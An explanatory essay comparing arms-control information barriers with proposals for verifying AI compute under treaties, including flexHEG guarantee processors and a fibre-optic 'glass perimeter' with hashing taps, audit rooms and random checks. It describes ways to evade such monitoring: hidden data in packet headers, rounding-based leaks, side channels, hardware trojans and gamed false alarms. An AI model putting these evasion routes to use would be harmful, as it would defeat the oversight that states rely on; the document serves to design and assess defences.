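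Brotz proposes checking a device throughout its development. The parties first agree on a complete list of functions. They compare the circuit design with that list, then the netlist with the circuit design, then the layout with the netlist, and so on to the working device. At each stage, they confirm that the output contains all the agreed functions and no others. Once a stage has passed, its output becomes the trusted reference for the next. After the whole device has passed, a simple bit-for-bit comparison can show whether its software has changed.

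Open chip design lets outsiders carry out much the same chain of checks. Brotz wrote that many of the tools for treaty equipment did not exist yet and suggested adapting those used by the chip industry. He proposed measuring how often each tool accepts a faithful design and how often it catches a deliberately altered one.

Sandia has since applied some of this thinking to a barrier built around an FPGA, described in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023). The team chose an FPGA partly because it avoids the unneeded functions of a microprocessor. The same hardware could serve different sensors, so the parties would not have to inspect a new device for each kind of measurement.

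A year later, the team proposed splitting the supply between the two parties in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024). The host supplies the red side's hardware, and the inspector supplies its firmware. Each party also brings its own black side and reads the result there. The host knows that its hardware contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector knows which calculation it loaded. The hardware could still carry out the calculation wrongly, but to cheat, the host would have to build a circuit that corrupts the inspector's code in a way that helps the host.

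### Removing the computer

The most recent prototypes get rid of most of the electronics. The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) describes two Sandia devices that compare two objects directly, one using neutrons and the other gamma rays. A detector sits inside a rotating mask, with one object on each side. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the opposite half is solid. If the objects are identical, the radiation let through from one makes up for the radiation blocked from the other, so the total count stays constant as the mask rotates.

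In Sandia's planned procedure, the only data-processing equipment is a counter with an upper and a lower alarm. Inspectors can examine everything, including the detector and the mask. In August 2025, the team took both devices to Pantex, the US warhead assembly plant, and measured two mock weapons with their explosives removed. The data distinguished a matching pair from a mismatched one. Since there were only two objects, the matching pair presumably combined two measurements of the same object, which the plan allowed.

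The procedure still hides the actual counts from the inspectors, because small fluctuations over many measurements could reveal design details. At least one of the objects compared must be a warhead that the inspectors already trust.

Cryptography is another way to reduce the need for custom hardware. Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024), in *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*, built a prototype that encrypts the measurement and lets inspectors analyse the encrypted data later, wherever they like. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "passport" that tracks each warhead through its life and proves compliance without revealing the full record. But inspectors still need confidence in the sensor that supplies the prototype's data, and a passport cannot show that the object it describes is a warhead.

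These ideas are unlikely to be tried in a treaty soon. Nothing has replaced New START, and Mayhew and colleagues expect a planned United Nations expert group on disarmament verification to start work only in 2027.

### From warheads to data centres

Brotz's rule about sole control is a serious problem for AI hardware. Inspectors can watch a nuclear barrier throughout a measurement, but a data centre's owner might have sole control of a guarantee processor for years. Under that rule, the processor counts as the owner's equipment once the inspectors leave, unless they can later tell from its secure enclosure that nobody has interfered with it. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state can defeat most seals and locks undetected. Inspectors would therefore want to remove working devices at random and dissect them after the devices had erased any secrets.

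Random selection suits AI hardware well because losing a few hundred devices matters little to an owner with 100,000. Examining every device is a poor fit because, at New START's eight hours per device, one person would need more than 400 working years to examine 100,000 guarantee processors.

A chip as simple as the 6502 is only practical for very slow jobs. IBX II handles about 2,000 one-byte readings a second, while a fast network link between AI servers carries 50 million times as much data. The argument that a chip can be trusted because it predates its use in verification also gets weaker as chips become more capable. A processor made in 2015 predates the flexHEG proposal, but its maker could already have had reasons to plant a general-purpose backdoor for spying, and the same backdoor might defeat a treaty. Buying chips on the open market from several makers, as VNIITF recommended,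 would help against tampering aimed at one treaty but not against a flaw in every copy of a chip.

A guarantee processor would also release more information than a warhead inspection, which ends with a few lights, because it would send signed reports for years. If its timing leaked one bit a day, it could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in under nine months. VNIITF's fixed delay before each result would be a simple precaution.

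Luke argues from experience that the AVNG succeeded because the parties had already agreed on three narrow attributes, and that researching advanced information barriers without a specific agreement in mind wastes resources. FlexHEG goes against this advice because it is deliberately general, as is Sandia's reprogrammable barrier. Developers of AI governance hardware probably can't wait for the final rules, because the hardware takes years to develop and the rules are likely to change sooner than that. But every new set of rules would require new firmware, which both sides would have to inspect again, so general hardware will save time only if the firmware stays small enough to check quickly.

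## Can treaty verification do without mutually trusted chips?

After three decades in which no treaty adopted a shared device, some researchers have stopped looking for one. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft, Cankaya, a technical governance researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the field should give very low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. Under his plan, each state would compute only on hardware it trusts. The only parts both sides would have to accept are glass fibres and other simple components that contain no digital logic.

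### The case against a shared chip

Cankaya's central premise is that nobody can show an advanced chip has no hidden functions. A dopant trojan, for example, leaves the layout unchanged. He also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

The flexHEG reports don't offer such a proof. Their best reply is that the guarantee processor is small and open, so inspectors can compare random samples with the published design, and that the risk of detection may deter a covert adversary even if detection isn't certain. Cankaya defends his own plan with the same reasoning about covert adversaries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that overseers could send chips to randomly chosen test sites and give each customer a random assortment, so that a state couldn't steer a doctored batch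 into its own data centres.

None of this helps against a flaw in the design, which every chip would share. Petrie and Aarne warn that states taking part in the design might plant subtle weaknesses, such as an enclosure that a particular laser can defeat. Even so, Cankaya's premise is much stronger for AI accelerators than for a small processor made on an old manufacturing process. FlexHEG also leaves the accelerators untrusted.

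A trusted processor also depends on the chips that feed it data. The transceiver at the end of a fibre link uses a complex signal processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya notes that securing such a chip to the satisfaction of even one country's security agencies takes years. If flexHEG's guarantee processor encrypts and tags data before the transceiver receives them, the transceiver can't read the data or alter them unnoticed. It could still delay or drop data, or leak information through its timing. A slow open chip also could not encrypt all the traffic on such a link.

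Cankaya also doubts that rival states would trust a commercial chipmaker to resist its own government. The flexHEG paper *International Security Applications* concedes much of this point and suggests that, if states cannot agree on one design, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor, but they would still need a mutually trusted enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, possibly with one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

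Cankaya also wants a system that states could install in weeks or months using parts already on the market, because new AI hardware takes years to develop. FlexHEG's software and firmware versions would be quick to install too, but they rely on closed chips.

Cankaya expects that no seal or enclosure will reliably stop a capable state for the foreseeable future, so verifiers will need cameras, sensors or guards anyway. The flexHEG proposal also includes inspections and cameras. The best argument for its enclosure is that it can destroy the accelerator when the owner breaks in, which guards cannot do. Under Cankaya's plan, a state that expelled the guards would keep a working data centre. Verifiers could therefore confirm that a state has kept its promises so far, but they couldn't enforce promises about its future behaviour.

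### Glass fibre in place of a shared processor

Cankaya's arrangement, also called the Glass Perimeter, builds on earlier ideas for verifying AI work from outside the chips. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed "digital perimeters" that commit an operator to a record of a cluster's traffic. MIRI's earlier report on verification mechanisms explored using external network equipment to limit bandwidth. Training a large model takes far more communication between accelerators than answering users does, so a low enough limit could show that separate groups of chips were not training such a model together.

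Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for the links between a data centre and the outside world. It relies on these parts:

- A *splitter* fuses the glass cores of two fibres, so that light entering one leaves through both and each side gets a copy. It has no electronics. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope or swap it out and take it to a laboratory.
- A *one-way link* has a laser but no sensor at one end, and a sensor but no laser at the other. Splitters let the prover watch for any signal in the wrong direction.
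- A *converter* turns light into an electrical signal and sends it on as fresh light at fixed times. This removes any message hidden in the light's colour or timing. The prover owns the converter, and the verifier uses a splitter to check that it passed the data on unchanged.

The gateway also has to remove messages hidden in ordinary network traffic. Senders can freely choose some of the numbers in each packet's header. If an outside customer chooses port number 5000 or 5001 for each of 1,000 requests a second, those choices alone can carry more than 10 megabytes of hidden data a day. The gateway therefore overwrites these numbers with random ones. Neither side may control how the random numbers are generated, because it could then hide messages in them.

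A digital coin flip solves this. Each side picks a number and gives the other a sealed commitment to it before either reveals its number. They then combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing a 1 where the bits differ and a 0 where they match. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side picked at random, and both sides can check through splitters that the gateway used it.

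### One request, from capture to audit

Suppose the parties have agreed on one hash for every 150 packets, and each packet carries one *token*, a word fragment that a language model writes. A 120-token answer goes out to one customer, followed by a 70-token answer to another. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The next hash covers the remaining 40 tokens.

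1. The question enters a group of servers through the gateway, and the answer leaves the same way. The gateway cleans the headers and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
2. A splitter sends a copy of the traffic to the verifier's hashing device, which sits in the prover's building. The device cannot tell where one answer ends and the next begins. It simply hashes 150 packets at a time.
3. The hashes leave through the prover's converter. The prover computes them again from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that nothing else has gone out. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived.
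4. The prover keeps the traffic and records which hashes belong to which requests.
5. Months later, the verifier picks the first hash at random and sends its choice in over a one-way link.
6. The prover sends the two questions and answers into a sealed audit room on its own site, along with the model and the settings it used. The room contains at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party.
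7. Each computer checks that the traffic matches the hash, reruns the model to see whether it gives the same answers, and looks for forbidden uses.
8. If all the computers reach the same verdict, it leaves through another converter, with a copy for each side.

If the prover cannot supply data that match the hash, it fails the audit. If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about its settings or something may have malfunctioned, which requires an investigation. If the computers disagree, no verdict leaves the room. A malicious computer could leak one bit each time by disagreeing on purpose, so the parties need to agree in advance how many disagreements to tolerate.

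Hashing packets in groups protects the prover's secrets. A model may have about 200,000 possible tokens, so if each token had its own hash, the verifier could hash all 200,000 and see which one matched. Guessing the contents of 150 packets hashed together is infeasible.

Rerunning a large model takes fast accelerators, which neither side can inspect thoroughly. Cankaya proposes that each side's small trusted computer send the work to an untrusted accelerator without revealing the prover's claimed answer. The accelerator then has to do the calculation because it can't copy that answer, and the trusted computer only has to compare the results.

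Cankaya also has a fallback plan that would replace the audit room with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let the prover show that it ran a computation as claimed without revealing the private data. With a published method called zkLLM, 100 accelerators could prove about 10,800 requests a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many accelerators for the same number of proofs. Standard methods require the prover to reveal the model's architecture, and nobody has yet made them reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly.

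Whichever plan the parties choose, random audits are much better at limiting large-scale cheating than at finding rare violations. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 accelerators handle 17 billion requests a day. If 10,800 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be more than four million requests. If a state hid 1,000 forbidden requests every day, the audits would have about a 0.06 per cent chance of picking one on any given day, or 21 per cent over a year. This is a serious limit because the violation Cankaya considers hardest to catch, using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, may not take many requests.

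### Designs in between

Some designs keep processors inside each AI device but avoid relying on a single maker. One design, for two hostile blocs, uses a pair of processors that must agree. Another, by Petrie and Aarne, uses a majority vote among processors from three manufacturers.

The two arrangements fail in different ways. Suppose, for illustration, that each processor has an independent 10 per cent chance of containing a backdoor. An attacker needs backdoors in both processors to make a pair accept a false result, and the chance of that is 1 per cent. But a backdoor in either one is enough to make their outputs differ and lock the device, and the chance of that is 19 per cent. With three processors and a majority vote, an attacker needs at least two backdoors to force a false result or lock the device, and the chance of that is 2.8 per cent.

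On these figures, the majority vote is better if an owner mainly fears sabotage. But between two rivals, the third manufacturer would decide every dispute, and each side would suspect it of being under the other's control. A unanimous pair avoids this problem but needs duplicate security hardware. *International Security Applications* suggests that this need not rule out the design if the hardware is cheap compared with the AI chip, giving the example of overhead rising from 5 to 10 per cent.

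It also suggests having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure that its rival couldn't defeat. This would not work for guarantee processors, because the bloc that built them could plant a flaw that let it restrict its rival's chips.

Petrie and Aarne also suggest loading varied configurations onto FPGAs. For example, one configuration of a counter could count up from zero to ten, while another counts down from ten to zero in a different corner of the chip. A trojan that corrupted one would probably not affect the other. *Hardware Trojan Attacks in FPGA Devices* (Mal-Sarkar, Krishna and colleagues, 2014) proposed changing how software maps a design onto the chip so that redundant copies could tolerate a trojan. *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust* (Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues) describes a later version that used less power than ordinary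 triple redundancy and was at least as secure.

Some parts of an FPGA stay the same whatever circuit the owner loads. Cankaya and colleagues mention the fixed positions of its inputs and outputs. A trojan there could copy or alter data without any information about that circuit.

| Design | Collusion that defeats it | Shared flaw that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| One open guarantee processor | The designer and enough reviewers, or the foundry and its inspectors | Any serious flaw, since every device has the same design |
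| Two processors that must agree | Both blocs together, at the expense of other states | A mistake in the common specification, or a weak enclosure around the comparison |
| Three processors with a majority vote | Any two makers, or one government that controls two | The same flaw in two processors, or a flaw in the voting circuit |
| One FPGA with varied configurations | The FPGA's maker and whoever supplies the configuration software | A trojan in the fixed circuits, or a mistake in every version of the logic |
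| Separate computers in Cankaya's audit room | The owners of all the computers, at the expense of states outside the room | An input that misleads every computer in the same way |

### Weak points of the glass perimeter

Exact recomputation matters because any difference the auditors tolerate gives the prover room to hide a message. Accelerators round their results, so the order of operations can change the answer. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000 both times, but adding 0.4 and 0.4 first and then 1,000 gives 1,001. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that allowing for such differences leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. If 200,000 accelerators each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but it is by far the largest leak they identify.

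The remedy is to record everything that affects the rounding: the hardware model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the accelerators divided the work, and how many requests they handled at once. Cankaya has built software that reproduces the rounding for one model with 4 billion parameters, though he has not optimised it for speed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that does not require an exact match. The design measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output and treats the unpredictable part as possible leakage.

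Readers challenged this part of the plan in comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the online version of the draft. One argued that a single unpredictable component in the software would break exact recomputation, and that the burden would drive serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that the usual programs for running models already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that code from the Chinese company DeepSeek does so even when the number of simultaneous requests changes. The reader accepted this for running models but not for training them.

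Training is harder to verify than the use of models. Each step depends on the one before, so auditors need a saved copy of the model from just before the step they want to check. The accelerators also exchange far more data than a data centre sends to its customers. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so taps would have to record random samples. Cankaya suggests verifying the use of models first and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. This leaves out the most important part of a treaty that mainly limits training.

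A prover could also bypass the gateway by sending data over radio or the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* recommends tolerating leaks of a few kilobits a second, because blocking them completely would cost much more. At 5 kilobits a second, leaking a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years, but leaking a page of text would take about five seconds. The defence therefore protects well against model theft but poorly against a secret calculation with a short answer.

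To catch such a calculation, the verifier needs evidence of what the accelerators were doing as well as what left the building. Cankaya suggests, among other checks, filling their memory with random data and asking for random pieces of it, which would leave no room for a hidden model. The accelerators would have to pause their normal work, and wiping the fast memory in a group of servers would take tens of minutes. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so a precise timer might reveal that a server was using another server's memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a timer can tell the difference over a network.

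Cankaya's plan depends on guards and on continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre, the equipment they touch, the cables and the outer perimeter. The verifier's hashing device would count as the prover's as soon as the monitoring lapsed, under the arms-control rule that a device belongs to whoever last had sole control of it. The plan therefore replaces the problem of trusting a rival's chip with that of protecting one's own chip in a rival's building. That is probably easier, since people can watch a room more reliably than they can inspect a billion transistors, but it requires a permanent presence that a secretive state might refuse.

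The audit room needs even stricter protection, because the verifier's computers there handle the prover's model and customer data, and leaking just a few bits could matter. The room may need only three server racks, which would make strict security more practical.

Guards at known sites don't help against secret data centres. When a commenter pointed out that the plan needs reliable chip tracking, Cankaya agreed and called this an important problem outside the draft's scope. FlexHEG also needs a register of chips and a way to find chips without guarantee processors.

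False alarms could undermine deterrence even at a well-guarded site. Cankaya expects AI agents to judge whether an answer served a forbidden purpose, and they will sometimes be wrong. If an agent wrongly flagged one answer in 1,000, 10,800 checks a day would produce about 11 false alarms. One commenter argued that a cheating state could wait until the verifier had learned to dismiss alarms. A list of approved models would be easier to enforce, because whether a model is on the list is a matter of fact.

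The parts look affordable. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of what the monitored hardware costs. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing traffic would take 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives, even with very wasteful storage. MIRI estimates that the parts for its side-channel defences would cost under 1 per cent as much as the cluster, but this estimate comes from a three-week research project and, like the storage estimate, leaves out the cost of the guards.

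The larger uncertainty is whether the parts will work together. Splitters, one-way links and hashing circuits are established technology, and stock exchanges already use FPGA-based taps to record trades. But when Cankaya and colleagues published their design in June 2026, nobody had tested the complete gateway in hardware. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, less than a two-thousandth of what one 100-gigabit link carries. Other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that run at 100 gigabits a second, but only for settings where everyone trusts the device's owner. The draft also leaves open how to power the equipment safely, how to secure the verifier's link out of the building, and whether splitters will work on the fastest links inside a data centre.

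### Where open designs still help

Dropping the shared chip greatly reduces the logic that anyone has to check. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators serving customers would send out at most about 320 gigabits a second. Twelve hashing circuits could handle this, using about 13 per cent of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. A comparison circuit can be small too. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype that checks a processor's results before they leave the machine and needs only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which is small enough for formal verification to be realistic.

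Both sides also have to know exactly what such a circuit does. They can compare hashes only if they agree on which packets go into each one, so Cankaya and colleagues assume the gateway's specification will be fully public. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* argues that a tap's logic could be simple enough for people to inspect physically. Cankaya and colleagues also accept that transparent designs and supply chains could make some parts trustworthy to both sides, as an extra layer of protection.

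Publishing the chip design would let outsiders look for flaws before a treaty depends on it, which matters because each state could practise attacks on a private replica. But if all the computers in an audit room used the same open processor, one undiscovered flaw could defeat them all, and checking one against another would be worthless. The parties would do better to share the specification and tests but build at least some of the hardware and software separately.

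Open designs may matter most to states that cannot design their own chips. Cankaya treats any chip that a state has not made and assembled at home as untrusted, which would leave most of the world unable to check anything independently. Such a state could load a public hashing circuit onto FPGAs from several suppliers and compare the results. It could also have an open chip made on an old manufacturing process and examine samples itself. These methods would give it weaker assurance than a domestic chip industry could, but it would not have to trust the major powers' claims or assume that they would never collude.
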